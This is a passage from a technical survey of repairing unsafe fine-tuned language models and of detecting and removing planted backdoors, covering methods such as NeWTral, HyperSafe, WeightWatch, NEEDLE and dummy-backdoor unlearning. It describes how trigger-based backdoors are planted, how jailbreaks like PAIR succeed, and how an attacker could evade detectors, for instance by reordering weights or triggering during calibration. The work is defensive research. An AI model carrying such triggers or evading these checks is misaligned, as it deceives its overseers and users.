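Training with squared error probably encourages this. Suppose that the safe adapters for two fields are (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the network can't distinguish their inputs. The output with the smallest average squared error is (1, 0), which keeps the shared 1 but loses the 3 or −3 specific to each field. Flow matching can also predict an average correction, but it adds that correction to the original adapter, so the expertise remains.

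Neither translator actually reconstructs the safe adapter. On Qwen-2.5-7B, flow matching moved 0.23 times the distance to it, and the cosine between its step and the right direction was only 0.10. The remaining distance, as a share of the original, is

√(1 + 0.23² − 2·0.23·0.10) ≈ 1.00.

The MLP moved the adapter 1.19 times the distance to the real safe adapter, at a cosine of 0.57 with the direction towards it, which leaves about 1.03 times the original distance. Both tools leave the adapter about as far from the safe one as it started, yet both make the model refuse far more often. Many different sets of weights must therefore produce refusals.

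### How the router mixes them

A third network, the router, decides how much of each translator to use for each matrix. It receives six numbers: the mean, spread, length and largest entry of the matrix, its size, and the position of its layer. From these it computes a weight g between 0 and 1, and the repaired matrix is

W = (1−g)·W_cautious + g·W_aggressive.

During training, the router minimises the squared distance from W to the cautious output plus the squared distance from W to the true safe matrix. If d is W_aggressive − W_cautious, the best value is

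g = (W_safe − W_cautious)·d / (2‖d‖²).

Suppose the cautious output is (0, 0), the aggressive output is (4, 0) and the safe matrix is (2, 1). Then g is 8/32, or 0.25, and the mixture is (1, 0), which is halfway from the cautious output to (2, 0), the point on the line nearest to the safe matrix. The router's target is always this halfway point because the two distances count equally. Its average weights for different kinds of matrix were indeed low, between 0.18 and 0.30.

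The router never received the safe adapter, yet across 1,568 matrices from Qwen-2.5-7B adapters, g had a correlation of 0.85 with the size of the correction each matrix needed and almost none with the layer's position. Part of the 0.85 may reflect differences between kinds of matrix, since one kind in the MLP layers needed the largest corrections and also got the highest weights.

### From 70% to 13%

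The table shows the attack success rate in percent, averaged over two classifiers and a keyword search. The number after the slash is the change, in percentage points, in the share of harmless expert questions answered correctly.

| Model | Untreated | Cautious only | Aggressive only | Mixed by the router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.6 | 21.6 / −3.9 | 22.2 / −34.4 | 7.4 / −8.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.4 | 35.8 / −0.6 | 14.2 / −43.3 | 10.4 / −6.9 |
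| Qwen-2.5-7B | 71.3 | 32.5 / −2.8 | 9.9 / −1.7 | 16.6 / −0.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68.3 | 14.2 / 0.0 | 22.0 / −26.1 | 8.0 / 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 68.9 | 16.2 / +1.2 | 12.2 / −27.5 | 7.5 / −0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.3 | 45.0 / +0.6 | 5.3 / −20.6 | 20.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 63.6 | 43.7 / +1.9 | 6.3 / −7.5 | 22.9 / −8.1 |

On average, the complete tool reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from about 70% to 13%, compared with 1.4% for the adapters trained with safety data. On four models, the mixture was safer than either translator alone. It did worst on the two largest models, where more than a fifth of attacks still succeeded.

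Arazzi and colleagues also report that the repaired adapters kept 88% of their knowledge. This figure combines two automatic scores of how closely the new answers resemble the old ones. One of those scores was about 85% for the aggressive translator on Mistral, even though the share of correct answers had fallen by 43 points, so the change in correct answers is a better guide. The complete tool lost an average of 3.7 points, compared with 2.8 for the adapters trained with safety data. There were only 160 questions, so differences of a few points on a single model mean little.

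### New fields, jailbreaks and other repairs

The main test used new adapters from fields covered in the tool's training. In a harder test, Arazzi and colleagues excluded one field at a time from training (academic subjects, biomedicine or chemistry) and then repaired adapters from that field. On four models, leaving a field out raised the attack success rate measured by Llama Guard by 0.7 to 6.7 points and changed the similarity scores by at most 2.1. The tool therefore transfers to new fields quite well, at least for adapters that the same team made in the same way.

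Jailbreaks succeeded more often than plain requests. PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting a request until one version works, succeeded 72% of the time on the untreated adapters and 28% on the repaired ones, again as classified by Llama Guard. The success rate of an attack that reverses the order of the words in a request fell from 89% to 33%.

The next table compares NeWTral with three repairs described earlier: Safe LoRA, which projects the update; SPLoRA, which deletes parts of it; and CSULoRA, which shrinks parts of it. Data-mix training trains the adapter on expert questions and safety examples together. The last column shows how similar the answers are to those of the untreated adapter.

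| Method | Needs | Attack success before | After | Relative reduction | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-mix training | Both datasets | 71.4% | 2.0% | 97% | 88% |
| Safe LoRA | The adapter's safe counterpart | 71.4% | 53.7% | 25% | 66% |
| SPLoRA | Aligned checkpoint | 54.1% | 46.8% | 14% | 73% |
| CSULoRA | Aligned checkpoint | 54.1% | 43.6% | 19% | 68% |
| NeWTral | The trained tool | 71.4% | 10.5% | 85% | 87% |

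SPLoRA and CSULoRA start from a lower rate because Arazzi and colleagues ran them on instruction-tuned models, which those methods require. NeWTral's advantage is still large in relative terms, but its translators had trained on adapters from the same fields, made with the same settings and the same safety data. The other three methods had no such training. Safe LoRA also did much better in its developers' tests, which started from aligned chat models. The comparison shows how valuable relevant training is, but the methods might rank differently on an unfamiliar adapter.

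NeWTral also saves its users time. Repairing one Qwen-2.5-7B adapter took about nine minutes, while training it with an added safety objective took 17 minutes. The same kind of training took more than two and a half hours for Llama-3.1-70B.

### Fourteen adapters from a public hub

Arazzi and colleagues then downloaded 14 adapters from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Some were for ordinary tasks such as correcting scanned text, and others were for giving risky financial advice or removing refusals. The repair lowered the share of answers that were both harmful and coherent from 49.2% to 34.9% on 1,000 harmful requests. It made 207 harmful answers safe and 61 safe answers harmful. Twelve adapters improved, one of them by 47 points, and two got worse by 4 and 6 points.

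The repair removed less than a third of the harm here, compared with about four fifths in the main experiment. Arazzi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the shapes of the matrices. They had trained the translators only on adapters of rank 32, so a matrix of any other shape passes through them unchanged. The two adapters that got worse had many such matrices. Converting one adapter from rank 64 to rank 32 before the repair reduced its harmful answers by 20 points.

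The test also attached five of the 14 to base models, although their makers had designed them to remove refusals from instruction-tuned models.

These two problems can't explain everything, because some adapters of the right rank also stayed harmful. A code adapter of rank 32 went from 69% to 49%, and one for role-playing characters went from 56% to 38%. Another possible cause is that NeWTral reads B and A separately, and many pairs of matrices give the same update. Doubling B and halving A changes nothing in the model, for instance, and more generally

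(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

for any invertible matrix G. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, showed how much this can confuse a network. They tried to predict from an adapter's weights which facial features had appeared in its training pictures. An MLP that read B and A directly scored 7.7% on a standard accuracy measure, while a network that first put every update into one standard form scored 50.4%. The same difficulty could make NeWTral less reliable on other people's adapters. It can't be fatal, though, since converting the rank-64 adapter gave it a completely new B and A, and the repair still helped.

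None of the people who made these adapters had tried to prevent the repair, and a publisher can defeat the tool by optimising an adapter against it.

### Corrections that barely resemble one another

The pairs of adapters can also be used to test whether one correction suits every fine-tuned model, as many simpler repairs assume. For each field, Arazzi and colleagues subtracted the unsafe adapter's update from the safe adapter's. The difference is the correction that would turn the unsafe adapter into the safe one. They then compared these corrections across the eight fields, matrix by matrix, on Qwen-2.5-7B.

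The mean cosine between corrections was 0.028, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. None of the 5,488 comparisons exceeded 0.30. For scale, the unsafe and safe adapters in a pair had a cosine of 0.207. The corrections have slightly more in common than chance would produce. *Mostly Reading* (2026), which compares 150 adapters that each learned a single document, reports that cosines between random updates differ from zero by about 0.00002.

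A single fixed vector can't closely match all of these corrections. Suppose they all have the same length and every pair has a cosine of 0.028. The average of eight corrections would then have a cosine of 0.39 with each of the eight, but only 0.07 with the correction for a ninth field. Averaging over more fields would never raise that last cosine above √0.028, or about 0.17.

Arazzi and colleagues conclude that no fixed direction can make an arbitrary adapter safe. This goes further than their evidence, because a repair can work without copying the ideal correction. Their cautious translator's correction had a cosine of only 0.10 with the ideal one, yet it prevented most attacks. RESTA also removed most of the added harm from quite different fine-tunes, using a vector that did not depend on the fine-tuning task. Those models descended from an aligned model, which may have made the problem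 easier.

Different random starting values can also produce a low cosine. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained the same adapter on the same maths data from two random seeds. The cosine between the two updates ranged from 0.07 to 0.36, depending on the learning rate. But the two adapters were effectively the same solution, since any mixture of them worked about as well. Most of the difference came from the matrix A, which LoRA fills with random numbers before training. A good check on the figure of 0.028 would be to train the pair for one field twice, from different seeds, and compare the two corrections. If their cosine were also close to 0.03, the difference between fields would explain little of the low figure.

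### A shared effect on activations

The repairs looked much more alike inside the running model. Arazzi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute a refusal direction in the base model without an adapter, then measured how far repairing a test adapter moved the activations along that direction. Near the output, the average shift was 36.7 for harmful requests, 17.1 for harmful requests with their words reversed, and 6.1 for harmless questions from the adapter's own field. The repair did not simply make the model more reluctant to answer everything, because that would have produced similar shifts for all three.

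Unrelated weight changes can easily have the same effect on activations. Suppose that a harmful request produces the input x = (1, 1), and that r is the refusal direction. The weight changes

ΔW₁ = r·(1, 0) and ΔW₂ = r·(0, 1)

both add exactly r to the output for this request. Yet they have no non-zero entry in common, so their cosine is 0. Each uses a different part of the input to recognise the same request. Adapters for medicine and law probably give later layers somewhat different inputs, so the weight change that suits one may not suit the other.

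This also fits Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that no linear subspace of the weights encodes only safety. If the activation effect is the common element, a fixed vector is more likely to work across models as a steering vector than as a safety vector added to the weights.

### HyperSafe: a classifier made for each model

*HyperSafe* leaves the fine-tuned model's weights unchanged and adds a classifier to screen each request. The classifier is a side network, 3% to 4% of the size of the main model, that uses the main model's activations to give each request a score between 0 and 1. The user gets a refusal if the score is above 0.5, and otherwise the fine-tuned model answers as usual.

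Training a side network for every new model would require safety data, so a second network, the hypernetwork, writes its weights. To describe a model, *HyperSafe* runs 50 prompts from the model's own field through it and averages the activations h at the last token, separately for each layer l:

a_l = (1/50) Σ h_l(prompt i).

The hypernetwork turns these averages into a complete side network in under a minute.

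The safety data is used earlier, to train the side networks that the hypernetwork learns from. The researchers fine-tuned two aligned chat models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, on each of 22 ordinary datasets. For each fine-tune, they trained a side network on about 7,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails and harmless prompts from the fine-tune's own dataset. The hypernetwork then learned from 18 of these fine-tunes to produce a similar side network from the activations. They tested it on the other four, then repeated the training and testing with different splits, for a total of 12 test datasets per model.

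The average share of harmful answers was between 19% and 31%, depending on the model and benchmark, and fell to 0.1% or less. The largest single value afterward was 0.7%. Average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.5% for Llama and from 73.0% to 72.8% for Qwen. Fine-tuning on a single safety example, the method of *Safety at One Shot*, also made the Llama models much safer here but cut their average accuracy to 54.0%.

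The comparison with Llama Guard 4, a general safety classifier with 12 billion weights, is misleading. The paper reports harmful rates on BeaverTails of 53.6% for Llama Guard and 0.1% for *HyperSafe*. But the fine-tuned Llama models gave harmful answers to only 22.4% of those requests without any filter, and a filter can't raise that rate. The figure for Llama Guard must therefore count requests it failed to flag, while the figure for *HyperSafe* counts harmful answers.

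It is also unclear how much the classifier needs to fit the individual model. When the researchers described the models without prompts from the models' own fields, average accuracy on four datasets fell only from 61.6% to 60.1%, and the harmful rate rose from 0.1% to 0.3%. A side network made for a LoRA fine-tune worked unchanged on a fully fine-tuned model, where it cut harmful answers from 14.6% to 0.1%. One good classifier for all fine-tunes of the same ancestor might work almost as well as a separate one for each model.

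The hypernetwork's training data mattered more. Leaving out the six fine-tunes on general instructions raised the harmful rate from 0.05% to 4.88%, while leaving out those on maths and code made almost no difference. The tests used plain harmful requests and ordinary task questions, which are easy to tell apart. They included neither jailbreaks nor harmless requests that look dangerous, so the near-perfect scores are weak evidence of how the method handles difficult cases. As with steering, anyone who copies the weights without the side network gets the unsafe model.

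### Who supplies the supervision

Users can apply either tool to a damaged model without supplying examples of safe behaviour, but only because the developers trained the tool on thousands of them. NeWTral learned what counts as a harmful request from PKU-SafeRLHF, and *HyperSafe* learned it from BeaverTails. The developers also have to repeat the training for each base model, because the translators are fitted to one model's matrices and the hypernetwork is fitted to one model's activations.

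*Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) describes a way to avoid some of this repetition for models that generate images. The method learns a mapping between two models' activations from harmless prompts alone, then uses it to transfer a safety direction from the first model to the second. It still requires unsafe examples, but only for the first model.

Users can help choose which safety rules a model follows, if the developer allows it. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Compliance2LoRA*, trained a hypernetwork that takes written safety policies on subjects such as violence, privacy and misinformation, and generates an adapter that makes the model follow the chosen ones. With every policy switched on, a 7-billion-weight reasoning model's share of safe answers rose from 80.0% to 97.6%. The tool also handled combinations of policies that had not appeared in training. With the misinformation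 and privacy policies both switched off, the model mentioned them much less often in its reasoning, but it mentioned the sexual content policy about as often as before.

But the experiments combined only policies that the developers had already used in training. A hospital that wants its model to discuss overdoses with doctors but not with patients would need a tool trained on that distinction, or would have to supply the examples itself. With repair tools of this kind, the tool's developer provides the training examples instead of the person with the damaged model, and the choice of examples determines what the repaired model refuses.

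## Finding and removing backdoors without the data that planted them

The repairs described so far deal with damage that anyone can measure by sending the model harmful requests. That test doesn't reveal a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a string of random letters. The model complied with 84% of harmful requests that contained the string and 5% of those that didn't, so a tester who didn't know the string would conclude that the model was safe.

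Trying more prompts hardly helps, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token triggers, and a trigger need not be a fixed string. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that need several words in different parts of the prompt, and others that respond to a topic, sentence structure or writing style.

Calibration also fails, because nobody can record the activations that an unknown trigger produces. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) looked for the main directions of variation in a backdoored model's activations. These directions separated triggered prompts from the rest when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included ten, and a defender usually has none. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that a trigger moved the activations of harmful requests close to those of harmless ones. Conditional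 steering, which acts only on requests that look harmful, might therefore never switch on.

### WeightWatch

Zhong and Raghunathan's own method, WeightWatch, starts from the weights, because the fine-tuning update contains the backdoor whether or not anyone has triggered it. Singular value decomposition splits the update to a matrix into directions,

ΔW = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ,

where uᵢ is a direction in the layer's output, vᵢ is a direction in its input, and σᵢ measures how large that part of the update is. There is a reason to expect a backdoor among the largest. If training repeatedly fits one example whose input to the layer is v, every gradient step adds some column of numbers multiplied by vᵀ, so the total has rank one. The examples that plant a backdoor all share a trigger, so their updates should largely add up in a few directions.

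The procedure has four steps.

1. Take the 20 largest output directions from the attention output matrix and 20 from the MLP output matrix in each layer.
2. Run ordinary conversations through the model, and record the lowest and highest cosine between the activations and each direction.
3. Flag any later input that falls outside one of these ranges at any token.
4. Optionally, remove the unusual component from the activation a by replacing it with a − (a·u)u.

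Suppose u = (0, 1) and ordinary activations have cosines with u between −0.2 and 0.3. An activation of (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.8, which is outside that range, so WeightWatch flags it. Removing its component along u leaves (3, 0).

False alarms become rarer as the ranges widen with more ordinary inputs. The newest of n ordinary inputs has a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low along any one direction, so with t ranges the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For Llama-2-7B, WeightWatch skips the last three of the 32 layers and keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's, which makes 2,320 ranges. After 45,000 conversations, this upper bound is about 10%. The measured rates were below 1%, probably in part because the method also allows a small margin around each range.

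The table shows results for nine setups, all based on Llama-2-7B. The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests. "Poisoned feedback" means the attacker corrupted the human ratings used for training. The last column gives false alarms on ordinary conversations, and all figures are percentages.

| Training | Trigger | Prompts flagged | Flagged by end of answer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
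| LoRA | One word | 100 | 100 | 0.36 |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100 | 100 | 0.38 |
| LoRA | Any of three words | 27.3 | 66.7 | 0.24 |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100 | 100 | 0.42 |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97.0 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Full | One word | 100 | 100 | 0.56 |
| Full | Two words together | 100 | 100 | 0.59 |
| Full | Either of two words | 93.1 | 93.3 | 0.60 |
| Poisoned feedback | One phrase or string | 99.7 | 99.8 | 0.70 |

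The paper gives the range as 93% to 100%, which is right for eight of the nine. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the exception to two of its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations. That can't be the whole explanation, because when they repeated the training with three rare words, the share of prompts flagged rose to 53%, but the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only to 70%.

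WeightWatch still did far better than BEAT, which checks whether adding the user's text to a harmful request stops the model from refusing. On the five models trained on poisoned feedback, BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a 2% false alarm rate.

### What WeightWatch depends on

The method needs the checkpoint from before the fine-tuning and a large supply of ordinary conversations, which puts it at access levels 2 and 3, although Zhong and Raghunathan call it data-free. The conversations need no labels, so a company that runs a chatbot already has them, but they must not contain the trigger. WeightWatch widens a range whenever an input falls outside it, so if an attacker uses the backdoor during calibration, later uses may look normal.

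Without the earlier checkpoint, the results varied widely between models. Zhong and Raghunathan applied the decomposition to the complete weights of the five models with poisoned feedback, accepting a false alarm rate of about 10%. The method caught every triggered prompt on two models and 41% on a third. On the other two it caught 6% to 7%, which is no better than flagging prompts at random. The largest directions in a complete weight matrix mostly reflect everything else the model learned, so a backdoor can easily be missing from the top 20.

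The quality of the attacker's training data also affected detection. In an earlier version of the experiment, poor examples left the fully fine-tuned models incoherent, and WeightWatch flagged only 56% of the answers for triggers that needed two words together. With better examples, it flagged them all. Real attackers may be careless in other ways that no one has tested.

WeightWatch is unproven as a repair. In the backdoor experiments it only flagged inputs, which an operator could then reject. Zhong and Raghunathan tested removing a component on models trained to forget a subject, and this sometimes restored the knowledge. An attacker who knows the method can also reorder the model's internal dimensions, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes subtracting the earlier checkpoint's weights meaningless. A defender would notice the reordering because the weights would differ so much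 from the earlier ones, but would still have to undo it.

### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

Many removal methods need the trigger, so researchers have built scanners that try to recover it. One of them, the Trigger in the Haystack scanner from 2026, has the model generate text without a prompt, on the theory that a model that has memorised its poisoned examples will sometimes reproduce them.

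*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this idea on a model whose backdoor responded to text expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. That sample was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have triggered the backdoor. The case was realistic but hard for the scanner, because a trigger defined by tone has no fixed wording to memorise.

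Other scanners search for a string that makes the model behave oddly. This search has some chance of success because a backdoor often responds to more than its original trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that other words also produced harmful answers. In the experiment by Iwahana and colleagues, the word "BadMagic" raised the rate of harmful answers from 5% to 33% on the model backdoored with the random string, although that model had never been trained on the word.

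A search for a trigger still needs a score that improves as it gets closer. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026), which studies backdoors that make text invisible to a model, scored candidate triggers by how much they disturbed the model's attention. The true trigger ranked first of 192 candidates on every backdoored model. But searches from random starting points never found it, and their best scores were lower than the true trigger's by factors of 2.4 to 5,700. The score is almost flat except near the trigger, so it can't guide a search that starts far away.

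Results are better for simpler backdoors. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compared several search methods on models that classify text. Older methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb" for only some combinations of model and data, and they fell furthest behind the new method on the three-word trigger "Tell me seriously". The scanner BAIT reconstructs the attacker's planted answer instead of the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reports that BAIT got a perfect score on a new round of test models without tuning. The planted answers in these tests were random sentences. BAIT has no such sentence to reconstruct when a backdoor makes a model comply with any harmful request.

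A defender can also wait until someone uses the trigger. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, do this for models that fill in masked tokens at any position instead of writing from left to right. Their method, UNMASK, hides each token of an incoming prompt in turn and measures how much the predicted answer changes. It multiplies this influence by

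m/(m + c),

where c is the probability of the token given the rest of the prompt and m is its probability with the whole prompt hidden. A word that fits its context might have m = 0.001 and c = 0.1, which gives a factor of 0.01. For a trigger dropped in at random, c might be 0.00001, and the factor is 0.99. UNMASK therefore looks for tokens that control the answer but don't belong in the prompt.

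It caught 99.3% of triggered prompts at a false alarm rate of 5%, and nearly always identified the right token. Wang and colleagues then used the trigger to retrain the backdoored model to match a frozen copy's predictions on 512 clean prompts, so the prompts needed no labels or answers. The average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%.

### Editing the weights when the trigger is known

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, use a method called NEEDLE to remove a known trigger's effect without retraining, an earlier checkpoint or the poisoned data. The defender runs the same prompts with and without the trigger, averages the activations over the answers in each case, and subtracts one average from the other. The defender then removes the part of this difference that lies along the no-trigger average and scales the rest to length 1, which gives a backdoor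 direction b.

Measuring over the answer is probably a good choice. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied triggers that make a model switch to French or German. It found internal features that detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch.

Simply deleting b from the weights damages refusal, because b overlaps with the directions that control it. NEEDLE therefore also finds four refusal directions, the columns of R, by comparing refusals of harmful requests with answers to them. It then changes each output matrix to

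W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖², where u = (I − RRᵀ)b.

The vector u is the part of b that lies outside the refusal directions. Since bᵀu = ‖u‖², the new matrix's output has no component along b, and since Rᵀu = 0, its components along the refusal directions are unchanged. For example, suppose b is (0.6, 0.8) and the only refusal direction is (1, 0). Then u is (0, 0.8), and the edit changes an output of (4, 3) to (4, −3). The component along the refusal direction is still 4, and the component along b is now 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. NEEDLE edits the layers in order and corrects each one for the drift in refusal that earlier edits caused.

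Kim and colleagues tested three planted behaviours: the insult "You are stupid!", a stock refusal, and the insertion of a secret key into code. Each was planted with two kinds of trigger, making six attacks. They compared NEEDLE with four kinds of retraining. CROW encourages successive layers to produce similar activations, and BD-VAX makes its own backdoored variants of the model to find suspicious components. The table averages results over the six attacks. The first two columns of figures give attack success rates in percent. The last two are for Gemma and give the loss of general ability in percent and the change in harmful answers in percentage points.

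| Method | Uses the trigger | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Ability lost | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5 | 99.1 | – | – |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.5 | +4.0 |
| Clean fine-tuning | No | 69.3 | 65.4 | −0.8 | +1.4 |
| Fine-tuning with trigger inserted | Yes | 29.4 | 29.6 | −0.7 | +6.0 |
| CROW | No | 5.0 | 63.3 | 14.8 | +19.8 |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6 | 27.8 | −1.6 | +6.5 |

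The simplest way to use the trigger, fine-tuning on ordinary instructions with the trigger inserted, worked better on most attacks than its average suggests. In the eight cases involving insults or stock refusals, it left a success rate of at most 1%, and it beat NEEDLE in seven of them. It failed on code, where 84% to 92% of attacks still succeeded, while NEEDLE stopped them all. But NEEDLE was calibrated on coding prompts, and the fine-tuning used general instructions from Alpaca. Fine-tuning on coding examples might have closed much of the gap.

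NEEDLE did worst on backdoors that make the model refuse, with attacks on Qwen still succeeding up to 15.5% of the time. The direction of such a backdoor lies mostly among the refusal directions, which the edit must not change. None of the six attacks turned refusal off, though backdoors that do so matter most for safety. Their directions would probably overlap with the refusal directions just as much, so NEEDLE may also be weak against them.

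Protecting refusal helped. For one of the insult backdoors on Gemma, deleting b alone raised the share of harmful answers by 14 points. Protecting one refusal direction reduced the increase to 12 points, and the full method reduced it to 6.

### Removing an unknown backdoor by way of a known one

Someone who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can plant a second backdoor and remove it, hoping this also removes the first. Iwahana and colleagues thought this could work because different triggers changed a model's activations in similar directions. They measured the average change caused by each trigger, using backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity between pairs of these changes was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same kind and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers as different as a word and a writing style.

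Their repair takes two rounds of LoRA training. The first teaches the model to answer 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", while refusing harmful requests without it. The second teaches it to refuse requests that do contain "BadMagic". Both rounds together took under nine minutes on one graphics card. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then answered harmful requests containing the original, unknown trigger. BEEAR, one of the compared methods, looks for a change to the activations that produces harmful answers and trains the model to resist it.

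| Unknown trigger | Before | Refusal training | CROW | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 75.8% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 90.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 76.8% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

The conversation score hardly changed for Llama, but Mistral's fell by about half a point out of ten. BEEAR cut the score of the model with the random string from 5.3 to 1.6. Refusals were identified by a keyword search on responses to 99 requests. Because the repair trains the model to produce refusals, the exact figures may overstate the repair's success, but the differences are too large for that to explain them.

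It is less clear that the planting matters. "BadMagic" already set off the random-string backdoor a third of the time, so training the model to refuse requests with that word might have weakened the backdoor even without the planting. Iwahana and colleagues compared their method with ordinary refusal training, but not with refusal training on requests containing "BadMagic".

The defender must also guess what kind of output the attacker wanted. When the dummy backdoor produced insults and the attacker's produced harmful answers, removal cut the attack success rate only from 80% to 62% on Llama and from 83% to 48% on Qwen, and had no effect on Mistral. The repair also needs new harmful answers and new refusals, which puts it at access level 5.

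In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found more transfer between different goals. Their six models each contained up to eight backdoors, which made the model switch to French or German, turn positive or negative, write in upper or lower case, or state "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". To remove one, they trained the model for 20 steps on 20,480 passages of web text, of which only about 205 contained the backdoor's trigger, followed by normal text.

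On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French backdoor, but removing the BOB backdoor left it almost intact. The two fixed-phrase backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly and usually survived the removal of the other backdoors. Training on the same text without triggers had no effect on any backdoor, so forgetting doesn't explain the suppression.

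To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each removal shifted the activations in every part of the model, on text containing the trigger of the backdoor they hoped to suppress. For removals i and j, the distance is

Σ |dᵢ − dⱼ|,

summed over the parts, where d is the average shift. A backdoor disappeared when another removal produced nearly the same shifts as its own removal would have. The rank correlation between this distance and the remaining attack success rate was between 0.88 and 0.95 on the Llama and Qwen models. A defender can't use the distance to check for an unknown backdoor, however, because calculating it requires removing that backdoor first.

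The most realistic test used Gaperon, a family of models whose developers had planted the French and German backdoors during pretraining. Bouger and colleagues added the other six later, and removing the lower-case backdoor also weakened the French and German ones. But every trigger in the study was a sequence of three unusual words. The models may have learned to ignore such sequences in general, in which case a backdoor with a different kind of trigger would survive.

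### Pruning and merging

The only method here that needs nothing but the damaged model comes from computer vision. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) starts from the idea that a small patch in a picture must cause a large change inside the network. A channel is one of a layer's outputs, and its Lipschitz constant limits how much it can change when its input changes. For a simple channel with weights w,

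|w·x − w·x′| ≤ ‖w‖·‖x − x′‖,

so the constant is the length of w. If the input moves by 0.1, a channel of length 3 can change by 0.3 and one of length 0.5 by only 0.05. The method removes the channels with the highest constants, which it can calculate from the weights alone. The paper reports better results than defences that require clean pictures.

The idea may not carry over to language models. A trigger word adds a whole new token, which is not a small change to the input, and refusal also depends on a few words having a large effect. Cruder pruning isn't enough. When Iwahana and colleagues deleted the smallest half of the adapter's weights, the random-string backdoor still worked 75% of the time.

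Merging with a clean checkpoint might also remove a backdoor. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) mentions two such approaches for language models, fine-mixing and fine-purifying, which change the weights to remove compromised parts. Interpolating with the ancestor would shrink a backdoor along with the rest of the update. For ordinary damage, one can lower λ until the model refuses harmful requests again. That test can't show how far to lower λ for a backdoor, because a backdoored model refuses these requests at every λ when the trigger is absent. The ancestor must also be clean, since averaging a fine-tuned Gaperon with the original would preserve the backdoors from pretraining.

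### What a clean result means

Testing a model for a particular trigger and finding nothing can be strong evidence that the trigger is absent. If a defender suspects one of a few hundred strings, testing them all takes little compute, and the true trigger stood out every time in *What the Model Cannot See*. The evidence is much weaker when a scanner searches without a list of candidates and finds nothing, because the same kind of search also found nothing in models that did have backdoors.

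If WeightWatch raises no alarm, the model may have no backdoor, or nobody may have used the trigger yet. The backdoor may also be older than the checkpoint used for comparison, in which case subtracting that checkpoint cancels it. Even millions of ordinary conversations without an alarm don't rule out a backdoor, because the attacker decides when to send the trigger.

A removal method can appear to succeed while the backdoor still works. Chapagain and colleagues studied a common method that trains a text classifier to avoid the attacker's chosen label whenever the trigger appears. Lowering one label's score raises the others, so the trigger may then force a different wrong label. If a trigger that used to turn every news story into "sports" now turns it into "business", the measured attack success rate is zero, but the backdoor still works. A better test compares the model's output with and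 without the trigger and counts any difference. Chapagain and colleagues use this comparison in training. Anyone who knows the trigger can run the test, but no equivalent exists for an unknown trigger.

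## Rebuilding or replacing the missing data

The repairs described so far assume that no safety data is available, but that lack may be temporary. Someone could try to recover the original data from the weights, have a surviving aligned model write new examples, or download a public safety collection. Recovered data would show what the developer taught the model. Examples from the aligned model can pass on its old policy, meaning its pattern of refusing some requests and answering others. Training on a public collection creates a new policy, which may match the old one on obvious cases and differ on borderline ones.

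### Searching public text for a substitute

The change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights contains information about the training text. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to select public documents that can substitute for an unknown training set. The method requires the checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning, and some knowledge of the training settings.

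If ℓ(x) is the loss on a document x, then training on x moves the weights in the direction −∇ℓ(x). The method, SELECT, looks for a set of documents whose combined steps point from the original weights θ₀ towards the fine-tuned weights θ_f. The score of a set is

Σ −∇ℓ(x; θ₀)·(θ_f − θ₀),

summed over its documents. When the task is classification, the fine-tuned model supplies the missing labels. Gradients change as training proceeds, so SELECT also computes them at several averages of the two checkpoints.

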